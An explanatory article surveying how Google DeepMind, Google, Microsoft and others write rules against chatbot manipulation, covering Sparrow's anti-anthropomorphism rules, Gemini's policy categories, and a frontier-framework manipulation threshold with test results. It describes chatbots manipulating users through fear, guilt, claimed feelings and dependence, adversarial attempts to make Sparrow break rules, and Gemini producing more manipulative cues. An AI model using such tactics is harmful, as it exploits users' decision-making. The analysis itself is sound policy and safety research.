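# How AI developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic address manipulation by their chatbots

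## The documents that govern chatbots, and what they mean by manipulation

Companies that build AI chatbots write documents that set out how the chatbots should behave. Some are public and run to many thousands of words, while others are internal instructions that outsiders see only when somebody leaks them. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage plausibly, which its developer then trains further to hold a conversation. People consult chatbots about their health, money, politics and private lives, so developers have to decide which ways of influencing users are acceptable. The unacceptable ways are usually called manipulation, which means influencing people by exploiting emotional or cognitive weaknesses, or by bypassing their reasoning, instead of giving them reasons.

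OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publish long documents governing their chatbots, with explicit clauses against manipulating users. Google and its research laboratory DeepMind, Meta, Elon Musk's company xAI, the operators of companion apps and the Chinese developers have taken different approaches. Some of their documents have no rule on manipulation by the chatbot itself, though the lack of a rule does not by itself show how the chatbot behaves.

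### Kinds of behavior document

"Behavior document" here means any text in which a developer, a state or the public sets out how a chatbot should act. The most familiar kind is the content policy, which lists output a chatbot should not produce, such as instructions for making a weapon or encouragement to self-harm. It binds the developer, whose staff train and filter the model to match the list. Large developers generally publish a version of their policy.

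An acceptable-use policy binds the developer's customers rather than the chatbot. It tells users, and businesses that build products on the developer's model, what they may not do with the model. It works as a contract, so anyone can read it. The developer penalizes violations through the customer's account. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of intended model behavior, includes a case that shows the difference. A business instructs its chatbot, Fred, to conceal that it runs on OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user asks, OpenAI wants the chatbot to deflect, as instructed. If the business uses such answers to mislead people, OpenAI may find it in breach of the usage policies.

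Fred's instructions would normally be in a system prompt, which is text the operator gives the model before a conversation and the user usually does not see. A system prompt applies only to that one product's chatbot, and the operator can rewrite it quickly. Outsiders can read it if the operator publishes it or a user gets the model to repeat it.

Rater guidelines take effect earlier, during training. They are internal instructions for staff and contractors on how to mark sample answers as acceptable or unacceptable. The developer adjusts the model towards the accepted answers, so the guidelines affect the chatbot only through what it learns from the marks. Developers generally keep them private, and Meta's became public through a leak.

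A frontier safety framework is a developer's published commitment to test its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and to add safeguards when a model reaches a set threshold. Google DeepMind's framework now has a threshold for manipulation. OpenAI's framework, which covers risks from frontier capabilities, is separate from its Model Spec.

Operators of companion chatbots, which people use as a friend, partner or character in a continuing relationship, publish policies on subjects such as users' ages and talk of suicide. These policies bind the operator towards its customers and are public even where the instructions for each character are not. State regulation is also public, and it binds every company that offers a chatbot in the territory, whatever the company's own policies say.

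A public-input constitution is a set of behavior principles that organizers draw from the proposals and votes of ordinary people. They usually publish it, but it isn't binding until a developer trains a model on it. Public input can also influence a developer's own text to a lesser extent. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company changed parts of the Model Spec in September 2025 after gathering views through a process it calls Collective Alignment.

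The Model Spec combines several of these functions, with content rules alongside rules on honesty, manner and whose instructions come first. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a formal framework for model behavior. OpenAI trains models towards it and tests them against it, but does not claim that they already comply perfectly. Each rule has a rank that determines what can override it. Nobody can switch off a root rule during a conversation, a business or user can override many lower rules by explicit instruction, and context alone can override a guideline. The rule against lying stands at user level, which is why Fred may dodge the question. How strong a ban on manipulation is in such a document depends on the ban's rank. OpenAI revised the text in September, October and December 2025 and again in August and October 2026, so any quotation from it needs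 a date.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a post for Google DeepMind, uses two imagined AI models to distinguish good from bad influence on a healthcare decision. One gives a person facts, and the person makes a well-informed choice that improves their well-being. The other uses fear to pressure the person into an ill-informed choice that damages their health.

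The fuller definitions come from a group made up mostly of Google researchers. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, begin with influence in general. They set aside coercion, which works through threats or incentives that a person cannot resist, and exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of somebody's circumstances. What remains is persuasion, influence that a person could in theory resist. Persuasion is rational when it offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A chatbot's message is manipulative when it meets three conditions:

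- it is likely to convince people to shape, reinforce or change their behavior, beliefs or preferences;
- it works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information;
- it is likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making.

Suppose the frightening chatbot describes one patient's agonizing death at length and leaves out how rare such deaths are. The vivid case influences the person more than any statistic would and leads to a worse decision, so all three conditions hold. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that emotion has a proper place in reasoning, so frightening someone is not in itself manipulative. A chatbot that warns someone that an untreated infection could kill them within days has given them a legitimate reason, though a frightening one. El-Sayed and colleagues also borrow a distinction from the bioethicist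 Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby between manipulation that bypasses reason, by working outside a person's awareness, and manipulation that counters reason, by stirring an emotion or desire that the person notices and that pulls against their considered judgment.

El-Sayed and colleagues class deception, which means instilling false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. Much manipulation involves no deception. For example, a chatbot can exploit a patient's guilt towards her children without instilling any false beliefs, so a developer that forbids only lying has not prohibited that tactic. El-Sayed and colleagues also count it as manipulation, masked as rational persuasion, when a speaker uses a language or technical vocabulary that the listener cannot follow.

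The three conditions proposed by El-Sayed and colleagues omit intent and covertness, which philosophers often include in the concept of manipulation. Daniel Susser, one of the paper's coauthors, had earlier defined manipulation with other colleagues as influence that is both intentional and covert, and Michael Klenk has since offered counterexamples to the requirement of covertness. Because the conditions consider only what a message is likely to do, rule-writers don't have to decide whether a language model intends anything, which helps anyone who has to enforce a rule on a chatbot. The boundary is still hard to find, as El-Sayed and colleagues concede with the example of a fitness coach who tries to get a client moving by both citing the proven benefits of exercise and shaming the client's body.

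### Process harm and outcome harm

King defines harmful manipulation as exploiting people's vulnerabilities to trick them into harmful choices. The 2024 definition doesn't require the choice to be harmful. A chatbot that frightens a patient into a treatment that cures them has manipulated the patient under the 2024 definition, but this isn't harmful manipulation under King's.

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the injury that a method of influence itself does to a person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from the influence. Rational persuasion does no process harm, but it can still lead to outcome harm. For example, someone might use good evidence to persuade a parent to serve a child a nutritious meal when neither of them knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Manipulation always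 does process harm and may also do outcome harm. Philosophers call this type of wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. Someone who accepts the idea of process harm can therefore still allow that manipulation is sometimes justified, for instance to stop a suicide.

El-Sayed and colleagues wrote in 2024 that technology companies had mostly aimed their rules at outcomes. For example, content and user policies barred models from generating text that might encourage self-harm. They grant that this works in clear-cut cases, but the same words can help one person and hurt another. A chatbot that persuades people to count calories may help one of them reach a healthy weight and lead another, who is already underweight, to lose more.

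They give several reasons for adding rules about process. People agree more widely that manipulation is wrong than they do about which outcomes are bad. Outcomes have many causes, so a method is easier to isolate and correct. People whose judgment a chatbot has impaired will also tend to choose worse, so a rule on method prevents some harm. The case is stronger for chatbots because they can adjust their tactics to each reply and shift someone's views over a long conversation in steps too small to notice, and no human reviews most of what they say. The argument from agreement is the weakest. People who agree that manipulation is wrong still disagree about which messages are manipulative, as the fitness coach example shows, so a rule on method shifts some of the dispute from whether a message's effects are bad to whether the message counts as manipulation.

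El-Sayed and colleagues sort the means of persuasion that such a rule might cover into six groups: building trust and rapport, seeming human, personalization, deception, openly manipulative strategies such as fearmongering and gaslighting, and altering how choices appear, for instance by picking a default option or a misleading point of comparison. Personalization does little harm by itself and can serve rational persuasion, since a good adviser fits the argument to the person. Rapport carries some inherent risk, because a machine that builds it may project feelings it does not have. The trust and rapport group also includes flattery and sycophancy, which is agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy.

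Lawmakers can also require both harms. El-Sayed and colleagues quote the European Union's 2023 draft ban on AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban would have applied only if the technique impaired a person's ability to make an informed decision, materially distorted their behavior, and caused or was likely to cause significant harm. It would not have covered the patient who was scared into the right treatment.

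### What OpenAI and Anthropic forbid

In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that the assistant must never "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and listed psychological manipulation first among the forms such steering can take. A separate red-line principle bars the use of OpenAI's models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation". On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the text around five values. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), and reports that the red lines are unchanged and that one of the five values is "Facilitate human agency". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that value as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

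Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to avoid actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive", and Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* lists "Non-manipulative" among the traits Anthropic groups under honesty. Both companies thus address manipulative methods, whether or not they cause harm.

### Where the approaches divide

Other developers forbid different things, and the example of the frightened patient shows how their rules differ. If a developer forbids the method, the chatbot breaks the rule as soon as it sends the message, even if the treatment is the right one. But a person or an automated classifier must then tell fair emotional appeals from exploitation across many conversations. If a developer forbids the harm, it looks at the result, or at whether the message belongs to a dangerous category such as false medical advice. That is easier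 to enforce in obvious cases, but it misses a patient who was manipulated and ended up well.

If a developer's terms of use bind only the user, a clinic that tells its chatbot to scare patients into booking appointments has broken them. But if the chatbot scares patients without being told to, nobody has broken the terms.

There is a case for leaving the matter to the user's choice. El-Sayed and colleagues note that people willingly seek out persuasion, in weight management and coaching for example, and a smoker who asks a chatbot to frighten them into quitting can fairly expect it to try. The hard cases are people who never asked to be persuaded and people who enjoy a conversation that is slowly making them dependent on it.

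All of these let the rule be written by a company that may earn more when users stay longer or buy more. A state or a panel of ordinary citizens can write it instead, but they too must choose between forbidding a method and forbidding a harm.

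## Forbid the chatbot to pose as a person: DeepMind's Sparrow rules and their successors

A developer doesn't need to define manipulation to ban a specific behavior that gives a chatbot influence over people. DeepMind banned one in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its researchers had built Sparrow, an experimental chatbot that answered questions and looked up evidence through Google Search, and had written 23 rules for how it should talk. Four of the rules forbade self-anthropomorphism, meaning that Sparrow could not present itself as having a body, feelings, a life history or a human identity. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) describes Sparrow as a proof of concept and the rules as preliminary. Google and Microsoft have since written rules that closely resemble these four.

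### What the rules forbade

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, set out the full list. Under the four rules on self-anthropomorphism, Sparrow must not:

- pretend to have a body or to be able to move in one;
- build a relationship with the user;
- claim to have "preferences, feelings, opinions, or religious beliefs";
- pretend to have a human identity.

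The other 19 rules cover matters such as stereotypes, threats, insults, and legal, medical or financial advice, and basic good conduct like answering the question and staying on topic. None of the 23 rules explicitly mentions manipulation.

Glaese and colleagues' starting model rarely produced harmful language unprovoked, so they had few failures to learn from and looked for risks in earlier research. For self-anthropomorphism, they relied on a taxonomy of language-model harms that Laura Weidinger, who also co-wrote the Sparrow paper, had published with other colleagues in 2021. Weidinger and colleagues warned that people may rely too heavily on a system that seems human, or use it unsafely. For example, someone who believes a chatbot cares about them might follow its advice about their medication without asking a doctor.

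Some of the banned claims are also false. Glaese and colleagues give the example of a chatbot claiming to have a physical body, which they say raters might let pass if no rule drew attention to it. A claim to have feelings is harder to call false, because people disagree about whether a machine could have them. Weidinger's reason still applies to that claim, because a user can come to rely too much on a chatbot whether or not it has feelings.

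The Sparrow rules remove much of what lets a chatbot seem human and some of what lets it build rapport, to use the terms of later work by El-Sayed and colleagues.

### From a sentence to a training signal

Glaese and colleagues began with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, and a handwritten sample conversation that showed it how a well-behaved assistant talks. They then had to turn each rule into a score that training could raise or lower.

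1. People tried to make the model break one rule. The researchers showed a paid participant a single rule and asked them to steer the conversation towards a violation. Someone with the rule on feelings might ask the model whether it gets lonely. Afterwards the same participant marked whether the model had kept to the rule.
2. A rule model learned to predict those marks. This was a further-trained copy of Chinchilla that read a conversation together with the text of one rule and answered yes or no to the question of whether Sparrow had followed it. The probability it gave to compliance became a score between 0 and 1. Because the rule's text was part of the input, one model could handle all 23 rules.
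3. A preference model learned what people like. Participants read an unfinished conversation with several possible replies and picked the best one, and this model learned to predict their choices.
4. Reinforcement learning combined the two scores. Sparrow wrote a reply, received a reward, and became more likely to write replies of the kind that earned high rewards. The reward added the preference score to the mean of the rule scores, after rescaling each so that the one with the larger range did not dominate. Replies also earned something for being valid and concise.

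During training, Sparrow responded to questions from an existing dataset, human conversations that the researchers had cut off partway, and hostile questions written by another copy of Chinchilla. It also generated conversations in which it played both the user and the assistant.

DeepMind illustrated the rule against posing as a person with a conversation about the International Space Station. Sparrow answers several factual questions using web sources, and the user then asks whether Sparrow would go to space. Sparrow replies that it isn't a person and adds, "I'm a computer program, so I can't go anywhere!"

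Suppose that during training the model had instead written that it would love to go and had dreamed of space since childhood. That reply claims a feeling, a life history and arguably a body that could travel. If the rule model put the chance of compliance at 0.1 for each of those three rules and at 1 for the other 20, the mean rule score would be 0.88, compared with 1 for the reply about being a computer program. The lower score reduces the reward, and over many such replies the model becomes less likely to make these claims. But the preference score can work against this if people find the answer about childhood dreams more charming.

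Sparrow used the same scores again when it answered a real user. It drafted eight replies, four of them from web searches, and showed the one with the highest combined score. Here Glaese and colleagues multiplied two numbers. One was the preference score, rescaled to between 0 and 1 so that a reply of average appeal got 0.5. The other was the geometric mean of the rule scores (multiply all 23 together and take the 23rd root), which falls further than an ordinary mean when a few scores are very low. The dreamy reply breaks three rules, and its geometric mean is 0.74. A plain reply of average appeal that keeps every rule has a combined score of 0.5, so the dreamy one would still beat it if its preference number exceeded about 0.68, meaning that the preference model predicts people would choose it over an average reply roughly two times in three.

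Glaese and colleagues found this tension when they trained a model on preferences alone. People liked its replies much more, but it broke the rules more often. Adding the rule scores and the hostile practice conversations cut violations to the lowest level they recorded, and people still preferred the result to the original model. They also note that many of the people who supplied preferences had never done the rule-breaking task, and so may have unknowingly rewarded replies that broke a rule.

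### How well Sparrow kept the rules

In the final tests, participants who set out to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. DeepMind reported that the original model, which had the sample conversation but none of the later training, broke the rules about three times as often. Glaese and colleagues tested 18 of the 23 rules, and training did not help with five of those tested, which covered stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice, but not self-anthropomorphism. They suggest this was because Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support medical answers and even stereotypes, and because they had collected less data on the rules most likely to upset participants.

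The data used to train the rule model give some indication of how readily language models present themselves as people. Participants got a model to break the rule on feelings and opinions in 41% of 4,302 ratings. The rate was 33% for human identity and 28% for relationships, compared with 8% for legal advice. These figures pool conversations with many models, so they are not Sparrow's final rates. They also count all breaches equally. Because the rule on feelings and opinions covers preferences, a model that names a favorite novel counts the same as one that says it will be lonely when the user leaves.

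An 8% rate under attack doesn't show how Sparrow would have behaved with an ordinary user, who may talk to it for months without trying to trick it. The rule model judged one conversation at a time, and the practice conversations in which Sparrow talked to itself had at most 12 statements. Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that their methods address only "instance harms", which a rater can find in a single example. A relationship can form over weeks through remarks that would each look innocent to a rater.

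### Why the rules were so specific

Sparrow's designers deliberately split good behavior into small rules. Earlier projects had mostly asked raters broader questions, such as whether a reply was safe. Google had collected ratings on individual rules for LaMDA, an earlier conversational model, but hadn't used them to reduce or measure violations of each rule. Anthropic had trained its early assistant with a single model of all human feedback.

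Glaese and colleagues argue that umbrella terms like "toxicity" are ambiguous, and they kept each rule short enough for a rater to understand on its own. Raters agreed with one another more on the specific rules than on one general rule against harm, with agreement scores of 0.53 and 0.37, where 1 means complete agreement.

That result matters for any rule against manipulation, because "manipulation" is also an umbrella term. A rater applying the definition from El-Sayed and colleagues must decide whether a message exploits a bias and whether it's likely to degrade somebody's decision-making, whereas a rater applying Sparrow's rule only has to notice that the chatbot said it felt sad. This suggests that raters would disagree about a manipulation rule as much as they did about harm in general, though the Sparrow study didn't test one. Even for specific rules, agreement was only 0.53, which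 is far from complete.

### Google's version for minors

In April 2026 two Google executives, Jones Bell and Richardson (2026), described a very similar ban for the company's chatbot, Gemini. *An update on our mental health work* lists protections that stop Gemini from acting like a companion, including guardrails against claiming to be human or to have human attributes. Other protections, which they say are meant to prevent emotional dependence, steer it away from language that "simulates intimacy or expresses needs".

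These closely match three of Sparrow's rules. The ban on claiming to be human repeats the rule on human identity, and the bans on simulated intimacy and expressed needs cover relationships and feelings. Google's wording is usefully narrower because it singles out needs. A chatbot that says it needs the user gives them a reason to stay that is unrelated to what they came for, while one that says it likes a certain film does not. The stated purpose has also changed, from preventing overreliance and unsafe use under Sparrow's rules to preventing emotional dependence.

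Jones Bell and Richardson describe all of this as existing protection for minors, and they give no reason for limiting it to them. Age explains only part of the risk, since a recently widowed man of 70 may be easier to draw into dependence than a sociable 17-year-old. One possible defense of the limit is that adults may knowingly choose a chatbot with a personality, and a company should be slower to overrule adults than minors.

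One measure in the same post has no age limit and might help adults. Google has trained Gemini not to agree with or reinforce false beliefs, and to distinguish gently between a person's experience and objective fact. This would cover an adult who tells Gemini that it loves them, if Google considers that belief false, but Jones Bell and Richardson don't discuss that case. Google's general guidelines for Gemini instead list harmful kinds of output.

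### Microsoft's case against chatbots that seem conscious

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, has argued for a wider ban than Sparrow's. *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (Suleyman, 2025) uses the term "seemingly conscious AI" for a system that shows all the outward signs of consciousness without being conscious. It would combine fluent language, an empathetic personality and a long memory with claims to subjective experience, a sense of self, apparent motives and the freedom to pursue its own goals. Suleyman argues that developers could build one with existing technology and some that would mature within two or three years.

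Suleyman sets aside whether such a system would really be conscious, because people will respond to how it appears. He worries most that many of them will believe it is conscious and campaign for AI rights and even citizenship, which would divide society and draw concern away from humans and animals. He also fears that talk of machine welfare will worsen delusions and dependence. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Suleyman proposes that AI should not claim "experiences, feelings or emotions like shame, guilt, jealousy". A person might use several of those emotions to keep a partner from leaving. Ghauri (2026) reports that Suleyman, on a podcast, gave "I felt sad you didn't talk to me yesterday" as a sentence that a chatbot should never produce.

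Suleyman (2026) goes further than a ban in *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits*, calling for systems that consistently work to "puncture the illusion" that they are sentient. Sparrow did something like this when it said it couldn't go to space, but the user's question had invited that answer. A chatbot could also follow the principle by interrupting someone's account of a bereavement to point out that it is software, which would probably hurt them.

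The same essay suggests that chatbots talk this way because people write in the first person, so a model that learns to predict their text learns to produce "I decided" and similar phrases. This fits the high violation rates in Sparrow's training data, which came from models that nobody had designed to have feelings. It fits less well with Suleyman's earlier statement that seemingly conscious AI will arise only if someone engineers it. Both can be true if claims of feeling come from the training text but the full illusion takes deliberate design. Francesca Rossi of IBM is less sure that it does. In an article published by IBM, Rossi points out that developers may add natural language, memory and empathy separately, because each is useful, and get a seemingly conscious AI when the three are combined.

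By September 2026 the argument had become a dispute with Anthropic, whose constitution for Claude leaves open whether the model is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) objects that Anthropic trains Claude on this text and then takes Claude's expressions of uncertainty as a hint that it may have an inner life. He also argues that the training encourages Claude to imitate a person, that consciousness probably arises only in living things, and that people would struggle to control a powerful system that believed it had rights.

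The objection about circular reasoning is a good one, but it also applies to a chatbot trained to deny having feelings. Its denials come from training too, so they are no better as evidence. Suleyman's confidence that there is nothing to report therefore has to rest on the other arguments, mainly the biological one, and the essay concedes that the science of consciousness isn't settled. *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* (Landymore, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Suleyman was willing to consider rights for AI models given evidence that they were conscious. Under the proposed rules, that evidence could not come from what the models told their users.

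These essays are not behavior documents. Microsoft's written rules are more scattered and apply to different people. Its *Responsible AI* guidance for product designers comes close to Sparrow's wording. It tells designers not to suggest that an AI has "emotions, consciousness, or social bonds", and to write in the first person only where this is functional and factual. The guidance governs designers' choices and does not commit Microsoft to training a model to match.

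A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* barred businesses that rented OpenAI's models through Microsoft from building erotic, romantic or companionship chatbots. Suleyman applied part of the same restriction to Microsoft itself in October 2025, when, according to Fortune (2025), the company ruled out offering "simulated erotica".

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) comes closest to a full behavior document. It is a draft, which the company opened to public comment for six weeks on 14 September. The 37-page code aims to keep humans in control of very advanced AI (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It takes priority over the wishes of businesses and users (Hennis, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*), and a model must fail at a task if success would meaningfully violate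 the code. As written, this is stricter than Sparrow's system, where a well-liked reply could make up for a broken rule.

Microsoft is not yet training models on the draft, and plans a revised version towards the end of 2026 to guide models from 2027. Hennis also notes that the draft covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, not others that the company uses or hosts. Any rule in it about feelings would therefore not automatically apply to a Microsoft product that runs on another company's model.

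### What a flat ban gains and costs

The best argument for this approach is that a developer can enforce it early and with little interpretation. A rater doesn't need to know what the chatbot intended, what happened to the user afterwards, or whether the influence was fair. If the chatbot may never claim to be hurt, it can't use that claim to make someone feel guilty for logging off, and nobody has to judge how much guilt is too much. Banning claims about a body or a childhood also doesn't make the chatbot less accurate, because those claims are false.

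If a user asks which of two titles suits an essay better, "I prefer the second" is a natural answer, but it violates Sparrow's third rule. A chatbot can often rephrase, for instance by saying that the second title is shorter and clearer, but this makes a judgment sound like a fact. According to the IBM article, Suleyman has urged developers to remove even "I think". People use that phrase to signal that they could be wrong, and a chatbot without it may sound more certain than it should.

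Role-play is harder to preserve. Read literally, the rule on human identity forbids a chatbot to speak as a sailor with a wife in Lisbon for a novelist, or as a shopkeeper for a language student who wants to practice. Both users know that they are talking to software, so neither is likely to form the mistaken trust that worried Weidinger and colleagues.

Such a rule was workable for Sparrow because Glaese and colleagues limited the chatbot to finding information, a task that needs little personality. They chose that scope partly because harm is easier to define there than in casual chat. Personality matters far more in general assistants and companion apps, and users notice when it is removed. Ghauri recalls that users were furious when OpenAI made GPT-5 more measured in 2025, and wanted the warmer version back. A developer could keep most of the rule's benefit by lifting the ban when a user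 explicitly asks for fiction, and by allowing opinions about the task but no claims to need or miss the user. Google's wording on needs and intimacy already goes some way toward this. But each exception would require raters to make some judgments that the flat rule had spared them.

No version of the rule covers manipulation that works without a persona. A chatbot can follow all four Sparrow rules and still frighten a patient with one vivid, atypical case. It can also flatter a user's business plan, invent a deadline or put the cheaper option at the bottom of a list, while reminding the user that it is a computer program. Admitting that it is a machine might even make its other advice sound more trustworthy.

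## Forbid the harm: Google's Gemini guidelines and its manipulation threshold

Google did not carry Sparrow's ban on posing as a person into its general guidelines for Gemini, which also have no rule on manipulation. Its frontier safety framework addresses manipulation by name, but only where the harm would be severe and large-scale.

### The six categories

Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* list six kinds of output that the chatbot should avoid:

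- threats to child safety, meaning output that exploits or sexualizes children;
- dangerous activities, such as instructions for suicide, buying illegal drugs or building weapons;
- violence and gore, if sensational, shocking or gratuitous, whether real or fictional;
- harmful factual inaccuracies, meaning false statements that could do significant harm to someone's health, safety or finances;
- harassment, incitement and discrimination, including threats, bullying and calls to attack people;
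- sexually explicit material.

Google adds that context, such as an educational or artistic purpose, can make a difference. It also concedes that Gemini will sometimes break the guidelines, because a language model keeps producing new answers to an unlimited range of requests.

Google promises to update the list as it learns how people use the app, but the list has changed little. The August 2026 text has the same wording as the May 2026 text, and Google was already using the same opening and first two categories in September 2024. Neither 2026 text has a category for manipulation or includes the protections for minors that Google described in April 2026.

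Google says in *Our approach to the Gemini app* that it is training Gemini on a "narrow set of policy guidelines" and wants the chatbot to refuse fewer requests over time.

### A frightening message with no false statement

Suppose a woman of 60 asks Gemini whether she should worry about forgetting people's names. The chatbot describes late-stage dementia accurately and at length, dwelling on a man who no longer recognizes his daughter. It truthfully adds that doctors cannot reverse the disease and that one study linked a certain supplement to better memory scores. Then it asks whether she wants to be the one who waited, and urges her to order today. It doesn't mention that many healthy people her age forget names, or that the study had only 40 participants. The supplement is harmless and costs $20 a month.

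This message meets the three conditions for manipulation that El-Sayed and colleagues proposed. It is likely to change what she does, it works through a vivid image and the fear of regret, and it leaves her less able to judge whether she needs the supplement.

The rules on child safety and sexually explicit material don't apply. Neither does the rule on violence, since an illness isn't violence, however graphic the description. The rule on dangerous activities would apply if the chatbot had told her to stop taking a prescribed medicine, but the capsule is harmless. The harassment rule covers threats, but the chatbot is warning her about a disease, not threatening to do anything to her. A rater might reasonably call it bullying if the chatbot went on berating her after she refused, but a single message in a concerned tone would probably pass.

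The closest category is harmful factual inaccuracies. Google's examples include medical information that conflicts with the scientific consensus, but every sentence the woman read was true. A strict rater could object that the message as a whole implies that the supplement prevents dementia, which nobody has shown. But the rule covers only inaccuracies that could cause significant harm, and for most people, losing $20 a month isn't significant harm. The rule would also apply to a calm, well-meant answer that gave the wrong dose of a heart drug.

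Google's description of its general approach offers slightly more. Google wants Gemini to follow instructions without conveying an opinion of its own, and to give a range of views when users ask for its opinion without sharing their own. Pushing a single product goes against that because it takes sides, but a chatbot that first frightened the woman and then compared three supplements evenly would comply. Google also wants Gemini to be "genuine, curious, warm, and vibrant", and does not accompany this with a limit on using warmth to influence people. El-Sayed and colleagues list rapport among the means of persuasion that carry some risk in themselves.

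Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) does not help her either, because it restricts what users do with the company's models, and she only asked a question.

### How the manipulation threshold works

Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework in May 2024. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, that made it the third frontier AI company to adopt one. The framework depends on what the company calls critical capability levels. A critical capability level is a degree of ability at which a model, without extra safeguards, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the procedure, which in outline has four steps:

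1. Staff identify the main ways in which a model could lead to severe harm, and work out the minimum abilities it would need. Those abilities define the level.
2. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, they test for those abilities. They compare the results with an alert threshold, which they set a little below the level itself.
3. If a model crosses the alert threshold, they assess how close it is to the level and draw up a response plan.
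4. If it reaches a misuse level, the company adds safeguards such as further safety training, monitoring and action against users' accounts, and writes a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must accept the argument before outside release.

Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation on 22 September 2025, in the framework's third version. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts while interacting with people, and if this is reasonably likely to cause harm on a severe scale beyond what would happen without generative AI. The framework does not name the high-stakes contexts. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially as research develops.

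The framework places this level under misuse, which it describes as the risk that "threat actors" will use a model's abilities to cause harm. For example, a political group could use thousands of chatbot accounts to manipulate undecided voters. Google DeepMind recommends less protection against theft for a model at this level than for one that could automate AI research, reasoning that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society has ways to defend itself.

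The case of the woman with the supplement falls well below this threshold, because she bought one harmless product and nobody was misusing the chatbot. In April 2026 Google DeepMind introduced a second type of threshold, the tracked capability level, for harm that is significant but not severe. It set these levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for the danger of a model escaping human control, but not for manipulation. It says it may add more levels.

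### Why only outcomes count

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) borrows the distinction between process harm and outcome harm from El-Sayed and colleagues. It sets process harm aside in a single sentence, on the ground that the framework is about capabilities. It lists economic, physical, psychological and societal outcome harms, and gives damage to democracy as an example of societal harm.

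A capability threshold has to separate models that can do something dangerous from models that can't. Any current chatbot can write a guilt-inducing message if asked, and that message does process harm when it sways someone who reads it. A threshold for process harm would therefore put every model on the same side. How far a model can move people's beliefs is a matter of degree, so Google can set a line above today's models and watch for a new one to cross it.

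This explains why process harm makes a poor capability threshold. It does not show that process harm is less serious, or that a developer couldn't set a limit on how often its chatbot uses manipulative methods. Google measures that frequency.

### What the tests of Gemini found

Google DeepMind tested how often Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, used manipulative methods and, in a separate test, how well those methods worked.

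In the first test, which was automated, a second chatbot played a user who had to make a decision, and software counted the manipulative cues in Gemini's replies, using the mechanisms that El-Sayed and colleagues had described. In one condition, the researchers told Gemini to help the user decide. In the other, they told it to persuade the user to adopt a given position and gave it manipulative techniques it could use.

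For the second test, the researchers recruited 610 people in Britain through Prolific, a website for paid studies. One group discussed a topic with a chatbot that was told to persuade them and given the same optional techniques. The other group read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. Everyone rated their opinion before and after, and the researchers recorded whether they were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

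Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, influenced people more than the flashcards did on most measures. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant, and neither came near the alert threshold. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the manipulation level. Outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and rated few of its answers as overtly harmful.

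In the automatic test, however, Gemini 3 Pro produced manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, including when its only instruction was to help the user decide. That condition is much closer to the woman's situation than one in which the chatbot is told to persuade. Google DeepMind said it saw no evidence that the extra cues made the model more effective, and that it would keep monitoring them and explore further safeguards.

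That finding is less reassuring than it sounds. People in the second test talked only to a chatbot instructed to persuade, so the study did not test what the extra cues do in an ordinary conversation. With 610 participants, it could also have missed a modest difference between two chatbots. And if the process of manipulation is itself harmful, more manipulative cues are a bad result even when they change no one's mind. A later study by Google DeepMind (2026), with about 10,000 participants, added a group in which the steering was not explicit.

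These results are now a year old, and the company has released several models since. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 15 pages on manipulation, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro, covering the routes to harm, the company's own assessment and independent testing. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse assesses how well Google can stop people from using Argon for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons, but has no section on manipulation. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the next model on 10 November. Under the framework, Google DeepMind repeats the full assessment for a later version of a model only if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for release.

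### The case for judging by harm

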